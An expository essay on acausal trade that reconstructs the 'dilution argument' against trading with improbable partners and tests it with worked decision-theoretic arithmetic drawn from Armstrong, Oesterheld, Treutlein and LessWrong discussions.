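# Acausal trade with a large class of possible agents: does the value of any one partner vanish?

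## How agents who never meet could trade

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate with or affect each other. Each does something the other wants, either because it predicts the other's choice or because the two choices are correlated. The agents might live too far apart for light ever to travel between them, or one might live long after the other. Neither needs direct evidence that the other exists. The idea grew out of decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, and the small literature on it consists of some papers and many forum posts.

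An agent in this position seldom knows of any particular partner. Its beliefs are spread over a huge range of possible partners, so it is not obvious that any one of them can affect what it does. This question only arises if the agent has some reason to trade with strangers it never meets, and the argument that it does starts from a very old game.

### The prisoner's dilemma with a near-copy

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a version played between an agent and her psychological twin, who reasons exactly as she does. They each choose once, in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets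 nothing.

Under *causal decision theory* an agent picks the act that causes the best outcome. Nothing she does can affect the other room, so she treats her twin's choice as fixed. Defecting adds $1,000 whatever the twin does, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and each gets $1,000. Under *evidential decision theory* she picks the act she would be happiest to learn she had taken. She cooperates, because learning that she had cooperated would tell her that her twin had too. *Functional decision theory*, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, has her ask which output of her own decision procedure would have the best result. Her twin runs the same procedure, so they will make the same choice. She cooperates because they each get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and only $1,000 if both defect.

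Strangers are less alike than twins, so their choices may not always match. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers a weaker case, in which an agent who cooperates can expect her opponent to cooperate with a probability of only 0.8. Neither paper applies this figure to the payoffs above, but if we do, and assume that a defector's opponent also defects with probability 0.8, the expected value is $800,000 for cooperating and $201,000 for defecting. With these payoffs, cooperating is better as long as the probability of a match is above 0.5005.

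That calculation is straightforward for the evidential theorist but harder for the functional decision theorist. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that in an ordinary physical model, the twin's policy is not an effect of the agent's own. The functional theorist has to treat it as a *logical* consequence instead, and doing that properly would require something like a formal theory of logical causality. It is even less clear what "logical consequence" could mean between two procedures that are only similar.

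### Superrationality and updateless reasoning

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, calls players *superrational* when each takes into account that all the others are reasoning the same way and know this too. If a symmetric problem has a rational answer, that answer is the same for every player, so they need only compare the outcome where all cooperate with the one where all defect. He denies that any strange influence passes between the players. Two schoolchildren on opposite sides of a country who divide 507 by 13 will both write 39 without either causing the other to do so.

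Hofstadter tried the game on twenty friends, each playing one round against each of the other nineteen. Each player got $3 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected, while a lone defector got $5 and the cooperator nothing. Universal cooperation would have paid everyone $57 and universal defection $19. Fourteen defected and got $43 each; the six cooperators got $15 each. One of the defectors, Scott Buresh, treated his own wavering as evidence of how the others would waver and guessed that about a third of them would cooperate, but then chose as though his own decision were not part of that evidence. By the same sort of calculation as before, cooperating has the higher expected payoff only if the chance of a match is better than 5 in 7, a higher threshold than when the stakes were a million against a thousand. The experiment doesn't settle what the friends should have done, but it is a reason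 not to assume that clever people will decide alike.

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, extends the idea from a circle of friends to a universe large enough to hold many civilisations. He argues that if we take the values of distant agents into account, they are more likely to take account of ours. He thinks the idea has little application on Earth, because here we usually have other evidence about what people will do, which far outweighs any evidence from our own choice.

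He illustrates the point with a postal worker. You are about to post your vote to cooperate in a game like Hofstadter's when the postal worker, whose forecasts are nearly perfect, tells you that eighteen of your nineteen fellow players will defect. Your choice was evidence about theirs only because you didn't know what they would do. Once you believe the forecast, your choice gives you no further evidence about theirs, and you lose the reason to cooperate. The same would be true if the forecast had been that all nineteen would cooperate.

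An *updateless* agent protects herself against such information by doing what she would have committed to before she learned it. In the standard example, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, he asks you for $100. On heads, he pays you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying looks like a pure loss. Before the toss, though, the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), so the updateless agent pays. For the same reason, she posts her vote to cooperate whatever the clerk tells her.

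A trader who cannot observe her partners across the universe cannot pick them out, but this can also help her, because she cannot learn anything about them that would break the correlation between her decisions and theirs.

### Correlation and prediction

Two mechanisms could carry such a trade, and they ask different things of the partners.

One way agents who never meet could trade is through correlation. The partners reason alike, so each takes its own choice as evidence about the other's. This is called *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, or ECL (Oesterheld's paper used the older name, multiverse-wide superrationality). A near-copy who shares all your goals has nothing to offer you in trade, since it is already doing what you want. ECL therefore needs agents who make decisions in similar ways but have different goals. Oesterheld expects there to be many of them, because agents who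 follow evidential decision theory, for example, can still hold all kinds of values.

The other mechanism is prediction, which can work between very different agents if each has a good enough model of the other. Newcomb's problem connects this mechanism to the one based on resemblance. You can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box holding $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if she foresaw that you would take it alone. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that such a predictor has, in effect, a twin of you inside her mind. A model can therefore replace resemblance as the basis for trade. In the simplest arrangement, each agent has the other's source code and follows the rule "cooperate if and only if the other cooperates".

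That rule could lead to an endless regress. To predict what B will do, A has to work out what B expects of A, which depends on what A expects of B. Oesterheld cites work in which programs that can read each other's code sometimes avoid this regress. *Acausal normalcy*, a forum essay, suggests that the agents write arguments or formal proofs about each other instead of simulating each other. This takes far less computation, and such proofs can support themselves without an endless regress.

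Writers use the term "acausal trade" differently. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, reserves it for agents who reach agreement through mutual simulation, and distinguishes it from ECL. Oesterheld is willing to count superrationality as a special case of acausal trade in which the agents' decisions are already correlated, so they don't need to model each other. He thinks this makes superrationality much easier to apply than trade by prediction. He recommends it to humans, whereas people usually discuss trade by prediction only for superintelligent machines. Either way, an agent needs some view of which other agents exist, so that it can judge which ones resemble it or which are worth the effort of modelling.

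### An example with time and space

Joshua Fox, who wrote most of the LessWrong wiki's article on acausal trade, gives a toy example of what such agents could exchange. It involves two utility functions, T and S (a utility function is a numerical score for how well things go by some standard). The most valuable resource is time for T and space for S. An agent built to maximise T may land somewhere with plenty of space and little time, where it can do almost nothing for T but a great deal for S. An agent built to maximise S runs the opposite risk. Both would gain if each worked for the other's utility function when it landed in the wrong place.

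Fox gives no numbers, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose one agent has utility function T and the other has S. Each agent is equally likely to land in an environment that suits T or one that suits S, and an environment yields 10 units for the function it suits or 1 unit for the other. If each agent serves only its own function, the expected yield for T is 5.5 units. If both serve whichever function their environment suits, it is 10 units, with 5 expected from each agent.

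The example passes quickly over why the agents would keep the bargain. On these numbers, T would do even better, at 10.5, if the agent for S kept the bargain and T's own agent did not. If only T's agent kept it, T would get 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so one of the two mechanisms is needed for both agents to keep the bargain. Fox relies on prediction. If an agent plans to back out at the last moment, a capable partner will have foreseen this and will do nothing for it.

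Fox adds that both sides must be clever enough to predict each other, and close enough in power that the weaker can offer something the stronger wants. Each must also care about what happens in places it will never see. He doesn't find this last requirement odd, since people already care about suffering in distant countries and even about the suffering of the long dead.

The example is easy because it has only two resources and two possible agents, and each agent knows what the other would want. Real goals may be complicated and require an intricate mix of resources. Fox concedes that an agent might then be unable to conclude that any specific partner has a meaningful chance of existing and trading. In the example, if the agent for S exists with probability *p*, T expects 5 + 5*p* with trade and 5.5 without it, so T benefits only if *p* is above one in ten. The probability that a specific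 partner with complicated goals exists will be far below that. Fox proposes that the agent instead consider the whole distribution of possible partners and weight its favours by the probability that each exists.

### Rooms, types and weights

Stuart Armstrong uses a model of this situation that is simple enough to calculate with. There are *N* rooms, and you are in room 1. Room *i* has an occupant with probability *pᵢ*, who wants to maximise a utility function *uᵢ*. Occupants can act only in their own rooms, but they care what happens in the others, and any of them may accept a lower score on its own function to raise someone else's. They will never meet, and they may not know how many rooms there are or what the other occupants want.

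Armstrong keeps *N* finite to avoid the paradoxes of infinite worlds, and counts a deal as fair when both sides gain equally, each by its own measure. He also rules out what he calls trade before existence. In his model, the fact that you might have been the occupant of room 7, with that occupant's desires, gives you no reason to serve those desires. Without this restriction, a thoroughly updateless agent might reason as if it did not yet know which agent it would be. Armstrong notes that trade could then turn into everyone maximising a single utility function, averaged over all the agents there might have been.

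The *reference class* is the set of possible agents over which an agent spreads its beliefs about who it might be trading with, which here means everyone who might be in rooms 2 to *N*. A *type* is a kind of agent, defined by its values and its situation. Two agents with the same goals but different resources therefore belong to different types, and any number of agents may share a type. Treutlein's model uses types in this sense. He writes *p*(*t′* | *t*) for the probability that an agent of type *t* assigns to some other agent being of type *t′*, after taking its own type into account. This probability is the *weight* of type *t′*, and when there are many agents it can also be read as the type's expected share of the population. Treutlein observes that the weight can also include doubts about whether the others reason in the right way to cooperate, so we don't need to track those doubts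 separately.

Armstrong's probabilities, *pᵢ*, are easy to confuse with Treutlein's weights, but only the weights must add up to 1. A new type can therefore enter the class only by taking weight from types already in it. By contrast, if a thousand of Armstrong's rooms each have an even chance of being occupied, adding another thousand leaves those chances unchanged.

### A disputed foundation

Acausal trade depends on causal decision theory being wrong, and many philosophers think it is right. Oesterheld finds the case against causal decision theory stronger than the case for it, but he reports a 2014 survey in which about 30% of professional philosophers would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as causal theorists advise, and about 20% would take only the closed one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both.

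An older objection to reasoning from correlation uses medical cases. Suppose a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. A naive evidential reasoner gives up smoking because it would be evidence that she has the lesion, but quitting doesn't lower her risk of cancer. Oesterheld replies that the correlation in this case comes from a physical common cause, whereas twins agree because they carry out the same reasoning, and that several decision theories allow an agent to cooperate with her twin and still smoke.

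Experiments will not settle the matter. If you cooperate with an exact copy and collect your million, the causal theorist will answer that the copy was going to cooperate anyway and that you threw away $1,000. Committing in advance doesn't give her a reason to cooperate with distant agents either. She would commit today to cooperating with copies that somebody will make of her tomorrow, because her commitment will cause theirs, but it can't cause anything in a civilisation that grew up independently on the far side of the universe.

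Even if some non-causal theory is right and strangers like those in Armstrong's rooms can trade, we still need to ask how much any one of them is worth to an agent who regards him as one possibility among an enormous number. We also need to ask whether a great many such partners could still be worth nothing together.

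## The dilution argument, step by step

An agent that assigns a tiny probability to each of its possible partners may conclude that trading with any of them is pointless. People have made this argument in forum posts and comments, usually a piece at a time. The reconstruction below puts the pieces in order and fills in the steps between them.

1. An agent cannot identify a particular partner. It has only a distribution over possible ones.
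2. The range of possible agents is enormous.
3. So no type of agent has appreciable weight.
4. The value of trading with a partner is proportional to its weight, or falls even faster.
5. So trade with any one partner is worth almost nothing.
6. So acausal trade as a whole is worth almost nothing.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are assumptions. The other three should follow from them, but it isn't obvious that they do.

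### Where the argument comes from

Armstrong comes close to the conclusion in *Acausal trade*, the 2017 series of posts that contains his model of the rooms. He says there may be no trade at all if every agent is unusual enough and has a distinct enough utility function, but he presents this only as a possibility.

A commenter in *Help me understand how do multiverse acausal trades work*, a LessWrong discussion, goes much further and holds that such trades "almost certainly don't work". The commenter argues that there are more possible agents than atom-femtoseconds in the universe (an atom-femtosecond is one atom for a millionth of a billionth of a second), so using even one of these to model a given agent's desires would give that agent far more than its share of attention. The best an agent could do is model some averaged distribution. Its partners would have the same limits and could consider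 it only as a member of some enormously broad class.

A rough calculation, not the commenter's own, makes the comparison easy to believe. The visible universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms and is about 14 billion years old, which gives about 4 × 10¹¹² atom-femtoseconds. There are more possible 375-bit strings than that, and 375 bits is only about 47 characters of ordinary text. Most such strings don't describe an agent, but a description of an agent could also be much longer than 375 bits.

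The commenter then turns to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal. The commenter argues that if even a very weak form of it holds, the net contribution of your whole class is too close to zero to affect a single atom. If it fails completely, distant agents already want what you want, so you have nothing to trade. Trade might work only in a narrow case between these, where intelligent agents have just 10 to 10³⁰ or so plausible sets of preferences. The commenter would expect the number to be far too long to write out. Even in the narrow case, both sides would have to be almost certain that the other exists. You would also have to want something done in the other universe more than anything you could do with the same resources in your own, and the commenter doubts that any such thing exists.

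The upper limit of 10³⁰ is odd if improbability rules out trade. With 10³⁰ equally likely sets of preferences, each would have a probability of 10⁻³⁰, which is negligible by any ordinary standard, yet the commenter still treats trade as worth considering. The computation that modelling requires may explain the difference, since a very powerful agent could work through 10³⁰ sets of preferences but not the larger number.

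Another participant replied that multiversal trade means finding one suitable partner, not trading with the entire multiverse. The commenter answered that finding one would require a search too large for galaxies full of computers. The commenter added that one partner wouldn't be enough anyway, because you would have to consider all the possible partners and "average expected value over all of them".

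Another objection in the same discussion is that we know very little about the population. If the universe is finite, you don't know how many agents there are beyond the region you can observe, or what proportion of them would trade with you. If it is infinite, you don't know the right *measure*, which is a way of assigning shares to the members of an infinite population. Someone replied that an advanced civilisation could estimate these things by simulating how life develops, or by surveying the technological species within its reach and extrapolating. Whether or not that would work, the objection doesn't support the conclusion that trade is worthless, because you can be unsure how many partners there are and still expect many. If you are 99% sure that nobody else exists and give the remaining 1% to there being a trillion other agents, the expected number of other agents is ten billion.

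### From many agents to tiny weights

Most people who write about acausal trade would accept premise 1, that an agent has only a distribution over possible partners. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, complains that discussions usually describe two agents who can model each other in detail, when each knows about the other only what it can deduce from its general model of the universe. This is a fair complaint about the examples, but an agent can know a lot about a distribution without knowing any individual in it. How much premise 1 matters therefore depends on whether an agent can trade with the whole class without identifying any individual partner.

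Premise 2 is about how many kinds of agent are possible, and the orthogonality thesis bears on it directly. The step from premise 2 to premise 3 is less secure. Weights must add up to 1, so at most a thousand types can have a weight of one in a thousand or more. If there are 10¹¹² types, almost all of them must have tiny weights, but a single type could still have a weight of one half while the others shared the rest. Premise 3 also requires the weight to be spread fairly evenly across types, and whether it is depends on how minds come to exist and on how an agent should form beliefs about them.

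The weight of a type also depends on how finely we divide types. Suppose a type of agent wants an apple on a particular table. We could divide it into a thousand types according to where on the table each wants the apple. Each new type would have a thousandth of the old weight, but nobody's desires would have changed, and one apple in the middle of the table might still satisfy nearly all of them. So a tiny weight is not a good reason to ignore a type if many other types would accept the same thing.

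Some sceptics think that choosing a partner is arbitrary as well as unlikely to benefit you. Another commenter on the apple post suspects that, for any acausal partner someone proposes, there are any number of rivals who want different things from you. The commenter compares this to a familiar objection to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that it is prudent to believe in God because the possible reward is so great, but countless other gods might reward a different faith. Anyone who claims that one imagined agent should change your behaviour, through a threat or an offer, has to explain why it outweighs its rivals, which means rejecting premise 3 for at least that agent.

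### How value depends on weight

The simplest reason for premise 4 is that a promise is worth less when you are less likely to receive what it promises. Even the post, which defends acausal trade, treats every trade under uncertainty as a bet in which a buyer should offer less when the return is less likely. If the favour is worth 10 units to you, a one-in-a-thousand chance of it is worth 0.01 units. This gives the proportional version of the premise.

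Value may fall faster than that, because the partner is also uncertain about you and so may do less for you. Armstrong calls this the double decrease, and his rooms can be used to test premise 4.

Considering a partner may also take some fixed amount of work. If it does, considering any partner below a certain weight is a net loss, because the trade could not be worth the effort. This matters for the last step of the argument, because a large number of partners can make up for each gain being small, but not for each partner being a net loss.

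### From each partner to all of them

Trade as a whole can be valuable even if trade with any one partner is worth almost nothing, because many tiny values can add up to a large one. Whether they do depends on how fast the value of trade with each partner shrinks as the number of partners grows.

Suppose there is exactly one other agent, equally likely to be of any type, and that it would do you a favour worth 10 units whatever its type. We ignore for now what you would have to do in return. The table shows the expected value of the favours if value is proportional to weight, and if it is proportional to the square of the weight.

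| | 1,000 types | 1,000,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional: one type | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Proportional: all types together | 10 | 10 |
| Squared: one type | 0.00001 | 10⁻¹¹ |
| Squared: all types together | 0.01 | 0.00001 |

In the proportional case, dividing the weight among more types makes each type less important but leaves the total at 10, so step 5 is true and step 6 is false. In the squared case the total also falls, so the sceptic's conclusion follows if there is only one other agent. So it matters which version of premise 4 is right.

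There may be many other agents, so it matters whether we average their value to you or add it up. Suppose one in a million agents would do you a favour worth 10 units and the rest would do nothing. The average value of another agent to you is 0.00001 units. If there are a thousand other agents, the expected total is 0.01 units. If there are a trillion, it is 10 million units. The average is the same in both cases because it leaves out the number of agents.

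The commenter who wanted to average expected value over all possible partners was right if the types are rival hypotheses about a single partner. Only one of them can be true, so the partner's expected value is the average over the types, weighted by their probabilities. But if the agents all exist at once and each does you a favour, you receive all of the favours, and their total value is the average multiplied by the number of agents.

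A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *ECL potential objections and FAQ* makes a similar point about actions that seem unlikely to achieve anything, such as voting or buying a lottery ticket. If agents all over a multiverse act as you do, an action with little chance of success in any one place can be reasonably likely to make a large difference overall. For illustration, suppose an action has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding and ten million agents take it, with independent results. The expected number of successes is ten, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99%. The commenter warns that the results may not be independent, since agents who reason alike will tend to make the same mistakes. Correlated mistakes wouldn't change the expected number of successes here, but they would make it more likely that all the attempts fail.

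Multiplying by the number of agents is safe only if the value of each one stays the same as the number grows, which may not happen. Each agent might divide a fixed amount equally among everyone, so that each of a trillion agents gives you a trillionth of what it has. You would then receive about as much in total as one agent could have given you by itself, however large the population was. Models of very large populations therefore bear on the step from 5 to 6, and they have to specify both how many agents there are and how each agent's contribution changes as that number grows.

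### Improbability, budgets and opposed desires

Sceptics often treat three different reasons for dismissing a partner as if they were one. Each partner is improbable, a fixed budget is too small to cover all of them, and two partners may want opposite things. All three reasons appear within a few lines of a comment on the apple post.

The post describes a student of history who learns of a lost civilisation that cared about having apples in particular places and would give to charity in exchange. Nothing is known to have destroyed it, so its descendants may still exist and may send $50 to the student's favourite charity if she puts an apple in the right spot. The commenter objects that real acausal traders would have no such evidence. They would know only that there might be infinitely many civilisations, and that at most a fraction 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of them care about apples in that spot. Half of those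 might want the spot kept clear, and might give to a "Puppy-Kicking Foundation" if they found an apple there. You also couldn't justify the computation needed to work out which half was larger, since 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of your computing power is less than one atom working for a nanosecond.

To separate the reasons, suppose there is one other agent, which could be any of a million equally likely types, and you have $100 to spend on pleasing it. If every type wants an apple in the same spot, you can please the agent without knowing its type, so it doesn't matter that each type has a weight of only one in a million.

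Now suppose each type wants something different. You can divide the money equally, at a hundredth of a cent per type, or spend it all on one type with a one-in-a-million chance of having chosen correctly. The weights haven't changed, but now your budget is too small. One way around this would be to find something that many types value, so it matters whether an agent can serve a whole class with a single policy.

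The commenter's worry about computing power is a separate issue, because it concerns the resources an agent needs to work out what its partners want. This worry is most serious for trade by prediction. Evidential cooperation needs less modelling, but an agent still needs some idea of what the others value to help them.

Finally, suppose that half the types want an apple in the spot, the other half want it kept clear, and both care equally. You can afford the apple, but you have no reason to put one there because the benefit to one half would cancel the harm to the other. The opening post of the multiverse discussion raises the same difficulty, that for every universe that rewards you for doing something, another rewards you for not doing it.

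None of the six steps involves cancellation, so a sceptic who relies on it must also assume that the desires of possible agents are opposed and in balance, not just varied. If the balance were exact, the desires would cancel however many agents there were. If it were slightly uneven, the difference would grow with the number of agents and could become large even though each agent counted for almost nothing.

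## What one uncertain partner is worth, and what many are worth

The last step of the dilution argument depends on how quickly a partner's value falls as the partner becomes less likely to exist. Armstrong works this out for two agents in his rooms, and his answer supports the squared version of premise 4.

### The double decrease

You and one other agent have different goals, and each of you can raise the other's utility by giving up some of your own. The first small increase takes almost none of your utility, but further increases take more. Once you have raised the other agent's utility by *x*, you lose *x* units of your own for each additional unit you provide. Raising it by *x* in total therefore takes *x*²/2 of your utility. The same is true for the other agent.

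If you are both certain to exist, the best equal deal is for each to raise the other's utility by 1. You each give up 0.5 and receive 1, for a net gain of 0.5. If you went further, you would give up more than one unit for every extra unit you received.

Now suppose each of you thinks the other exists with probability only *q*. If you both follow the rule "raise the other's utility by *x*", you are certain to lose *x*²/2 but receive *x* only with probability *q*. Your expected gain is *qx* − *x*²/2, which is largest when *x* = *q*. So each of you gives *q*, loses *q*²/2 and expects to receive *q*², for a net gain of *q*²/2.

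| Probability of the partner (*q*) | You give | You pay | You expect to receive | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |

When *q* falls from 1 to 0.1, you are a tenth as likely to have a partner, and a partner who does exist gives you a tenth as much because it is as unsure of you as you are of it. The gain therefore falls by a factor of 100, which is the double decrease. If you both kept giving 1, you would each lose 0.5 for an expected return of 0.1.

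The expected return is twice the amount given up in every row, so trading with an improbable partner is never an expected loss in this model, though it is worth very little.

Treutlein finds the same pattern in a large population with two types, where the utility each type gets is the square root of the resources spent on it. If agents of each type give the other type a weight of 0.5, they are 41% better off than without trade, by his formula. At a weight of 0.1 they are about 0.6% better off, and at 0.01 about 0.005%. The gain shrinks more slowly with the weight if returns are logarithmic.

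### Whose uncertainty counts

The double decrease applies to agents that already exist. In *Acausal trade*, Armstrong compares them with disembodied representatives of each utility function, who make a deal before any agent exists. He thinks they would do best to weight each utility function by the probability that its agent will exist. If both agents have the same probability *q* of existing, the weights are equal, and any agent that comes to exist raises the other's utility by 1, however small *q* is. Each utility function counts even if its own agent never exists. In expectation, it gains *q* from the other agent and loses *q*/2 through its own, so its net gain is *q*/2, which is proportional to *q* rather than *q*².

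An agent that already exists will find this deal much less attractive. If *q* is 0.01, it gives up half a unit for an expected return of a hundredth of a unit. It would keep the deal only if it were thoroughly updateless, and Armstrong's basic model excludes such deals.

The relevant probability for an existing agent is how likely its partner is to exist *given that the agent does*. If two agents can't both exist, neither has any reason to help the other. But if two agents each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of existing, and neither could exist without the other, they could trade as if each were certain that the other existed.

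The two agents may also assign each other different probabilities of existing. Suppose you assign your partner a probability of 0.5, but it assigns you only 0.1. Under one of Armstrong's rules, each agent gives as much as the probability it assigns to the other. You would give 0.5 and lose 0.125 by doing so, but expect only 0.05 in return. Armstrong points out that some agents would refuse deals like this one because they trade only if they gain by it, which makes the double decrease worse.

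A different deal could still work. If you gave 0.2 and your partner still gave 0.1, you would expect to gain 0.03 and your partner 0.015. So an agent that others think unlikely may lose under one idea of a fair deal and gain under another. But it can't correct their estimate, because, as Armstrong says in *Acausal trade*, an unusual agent has no way to let distant agents know that it exists.

### Many partners spread over many types

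Armstrong's example has only one possible partner, and he doesn't extend it to a population spread over many types. Suppose you expect *N* other agents, each equally likely to be any of *K* types, and every agent raises the utility of every type by *x*. You give up *x*²/2 of utility for each type, or *Kx*²/2 in total. Each of the *N* others raises your utility by *x*, so you receive *Nx*. The best choice of *x* is *N*/*K*, the number of partners you expect of each type, and your net gain is then *N*²/(2*K*). This ignores copies of yourself, so it is a good approximation only when *N*/*K* is small.

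| Expected partners (*N*) | Types (*K*) | You give each type | Gain per type | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0000005 | 0.0005 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.005 | about 5 |

The first two rows show dilution. With a single partner, the gain falls to a hundredth when there are a hundred times as many types. The third row still has 1,000 types, but with a hundred partners the total is ten times the value of one certain partner. You spend 0.005 on each type, or 5 in total, and receive 0.1 from each of a hundred agents, or 10. About nine in ten of the types you help have no members, but you still gain because the agents who do exist are all helping your type in the same way.

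The population can grow more slowly than the number of types without the total falling, because only *N* is squared. The total reaches 0.5, the value of one certain partner, when *N* is the square root of *K*. For the 10³⁰ sets of preferences in the LessWrong discussion, that would take 10¹⁵ agents. The gain from any one type would be a negligible 5 × 10⁻³¹, but trade as a whole would be worth as much as one certain partner. In that case, step 5 of the dilution argument is true and step 6 is false.

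In Pascal's wager, an enormous payoff makes up for a tiny probability. Oesterheld thinks that cooperation across a large universe is usually different because it relies on many small, nearly independent chances, some of which will almost certainly succeed. This argument is good if you are confident that the 10¹⁵ agents exist. But if you think there is a one-in-a-million chance of 10²¹ agents and otherwise none, the expected number is the same, yet you will almost certainly receive nothing.

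Treutlein leaves open what happens if there are as many types as agents. You would then expect about the same number of partners of any particular type however large the population is, and he suspects that the situation might resemble trade among only a few agents. In the simple extension above, the gain from each type stays the same as the population grows, but the total gain rises in proportion to the population because there are more types to trade with.

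### Known partners and synergies

Uncertainty about partners is different from having fewer of them. Armstrong considers three agents who are certain to exist and know one another's goals. Each raises the utility of the other two by 1, gives up 1 of its own in total and receives 2, so it gains 1. With *n* known partners, each agent gains *n*/2. Gains grow linearly, so an agent with ten partners loses a tenth of its gain if it loses one of them. There is no double decrease here, even though Armstrong introduces the idea by saying that weakening a trade network in any way tends to reduce trade more than proportionally.

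The double decrease returns if there are *synergies*, where an agent can help several partners together with less effort than helping them one by one. In *Acausal trade*, Armstrong gives the example of an agent who makes green staples, which pleases both a partner who likes staples and a partner who likes green objects. He adds that two agents can each be compatible with a third but not with each other. Staples can be green or blue, but an agent who wants green things competes directly with one who wants blue things.

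In the extreme case of synergy, an agent gives up no more utility to help all its partners than to help one. With two partners, each agent would give up 2 units of utility to raise each of the others' utilities by 2, and would receive 4 in return. Its net gain would be 2, compared with 1 without synergies. With ten partners, it would gain 50 instead of 5. Partial synergies would produce gains between these extremes, so each new partner would add more than the last, and losing one would reduce the total gain by more than an equal share.

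A good that everybody values comes close to the extreme case. *Moral public goods are a big deal*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, considers moving $1 from something only you value to something that all the agents correlated with you also value. They do the same, so you give up a little of what only you want and get much more of what everyone wants. In the extension to many types, a good like this would remove *K* from the formula, because you would pay for it once instead of once per type. A large number of types dilutes trade only if it means having to provide many things separately.

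The arithmetic also assumes that favours from different places add up. If a hundred agents each make a green staple, someone who wants as many green staples as possible benefits from all of them. Oesterheld describes a utility function that places value on there being at least one proof or disproof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, somewhere in the multiverse. A hundred agents who each supplied a proof would add no more value than one. Armstrong thinks it is almost impossible to trade with agents whose goals concern an average, since extra copies of the desired object may even make things worse.

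### The cost of finding out what a partner wants

So far, the only resources spent have gone to helping. If finding out what a type wants also uses a fixed amount *c*, trading with a partner of probability *q* gains *q*²/2 − *c*. This is a net loss whenever *q*²/2 is less than *c*. If *c* is 0.005, for example, trading is a net loss with every partner whose probability is below one in ten.

Adding more such types doesn't help. With a hundred partners and 1,000 types, the gain was 0.005 per type, or 5 in total. If working out what each type wants uses up 0.01, the result is a loss of 5, and doubling both the types and the partners doubles that loss to 10. Adding partners of the same types would help. With two hundred partners and 1,000 types, the gain would be 0.02 per type, which leaves 10 in total after subtracting the 0.01 per type. With 10¹⁵ agents over 10³⁰ types, trading with them one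 by one would be ruled out if working out what each type wants used up more than 5 × 10⁻³¹.

This is the best version of the sceptic's argument from computing power, but it assumes that an agent has to investigate each type separately and get the answer right. Armstrong expects preferences that are simple, or whose existence is easy to deduce, to take much less computing power to work out. Oesterheld grants that detailed knowledge of distant agents' values is hard to get and that missing a detail might spoil the result, but he argues that how much this matters depends on how values are distributed. If they form small clusters with empty space between them, a slightly wrong guess may benefit nobody. If they fill one compact region, it will benefit slightly different agents from the ones you had in mind, which is good enough when you don't need to help any particular species.

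An agent could also rely on rules of thumb that approximate what many types want. CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a post from the Center on Long-Term Risk about such rules, describes itself as "half-baked and unpolished". (MSR is ECL under its older name.)

### Constant costs and limited budgets

Armstrong calls his cost formula unrealistic. Its most important feature is that the first bit of help takes almost nothing from the helper, so even a very improbable partner is worth helping a little. Oesterheld describes two monarchs whose first bit of help does take something from them. The queen wants only paperclips, the king wants only staples, and each has a hundred tons of steel in a separate universe. Any steel the queen uses for staples reduces paperclip production by an equal amount, so neither can gain from trade even if both are certain that the other exists. If production became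 more efficient as it grew, splitting the steel would be worse for both than each making only what they want.

When each unit you give costs you a constant amount below one unit, trade becomes all or nothing. If the cost is 0.1 units, giving *x* has an expected gain of (*q* − 0.1)*x*, so you gain most by giving as much as possible if *q* is above 0.1 and nothing if it is below. Fox's agents, with their goals of time and space, faced this threshold. Above it, the gain rises in a straight line with *q*, so there is no double decrease.

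Constant benefits don't always produce a threshold of this kind. In a calculation by Oesterheld, *n* perfectly correlated agents each choose between one benefit for themselves and another for each of *k* agents picked at random. Any one agent has only a *k*/*n* chance of picking you, but *n* agents are picking, so you can expect to be picked *k* times. If you could either keep 3 units or give 2 units to each of two others, you should give, because you can then expect to receive 4 units. This is true whether there are a thousand agents or a trillion. The benefit isn't diluted because every favour goes to an agent that exists. If you could pick only from a list of possible types, and just one type in a hundred had a member, you would expect a hundredth as much and should keep the 3 units.

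Limited budgets also matter, but Armstrong's formula lets an agent spend as much as it likes. Treutlein adapts the formula for two people with fixed resources. Alice has 10 units and Bob has 5. Each unit spent on Alice's goals gives her one unit of utility, while a person who spends *r* units on Bob's goals gives him √(2*r*). If each spends everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.2. If each spends 2 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, she gets 11 and he gets 4. Both gain, but their budgets limit how much they can give each other.

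In a large population, a cap on how much each agent can give up reduces your gain from trade but also makes dilution less severe. Suppose 10,000 partners are spread across a million types. With no cap, you would give up 50 and gain 50. If nobody can give up more than 1, everyone gives less and you gain about 13. Doubling the number of partners then roughly doubles the gain instead of quadrupling it. But what you receive falls only with the square root of the number of types, instead of in proportion to the number itself.

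### Armstrong's conclusion

Armstrong ends his series undecided. He lists many reasons why a trade network might be small. Agents may be too unusual for anyone to guess that they exist, they may have incompatible goals or ideas of fairness, and their designers may have made them refuse to trade. But he also says the number of potential agents could be so absurdly high that a lot of trade happens anyway. The arithmetic above only partly supports this, because a larger number of potential agents helps less if it also brings in more types, and may not help at all if investigating each type takes a lot of resources.

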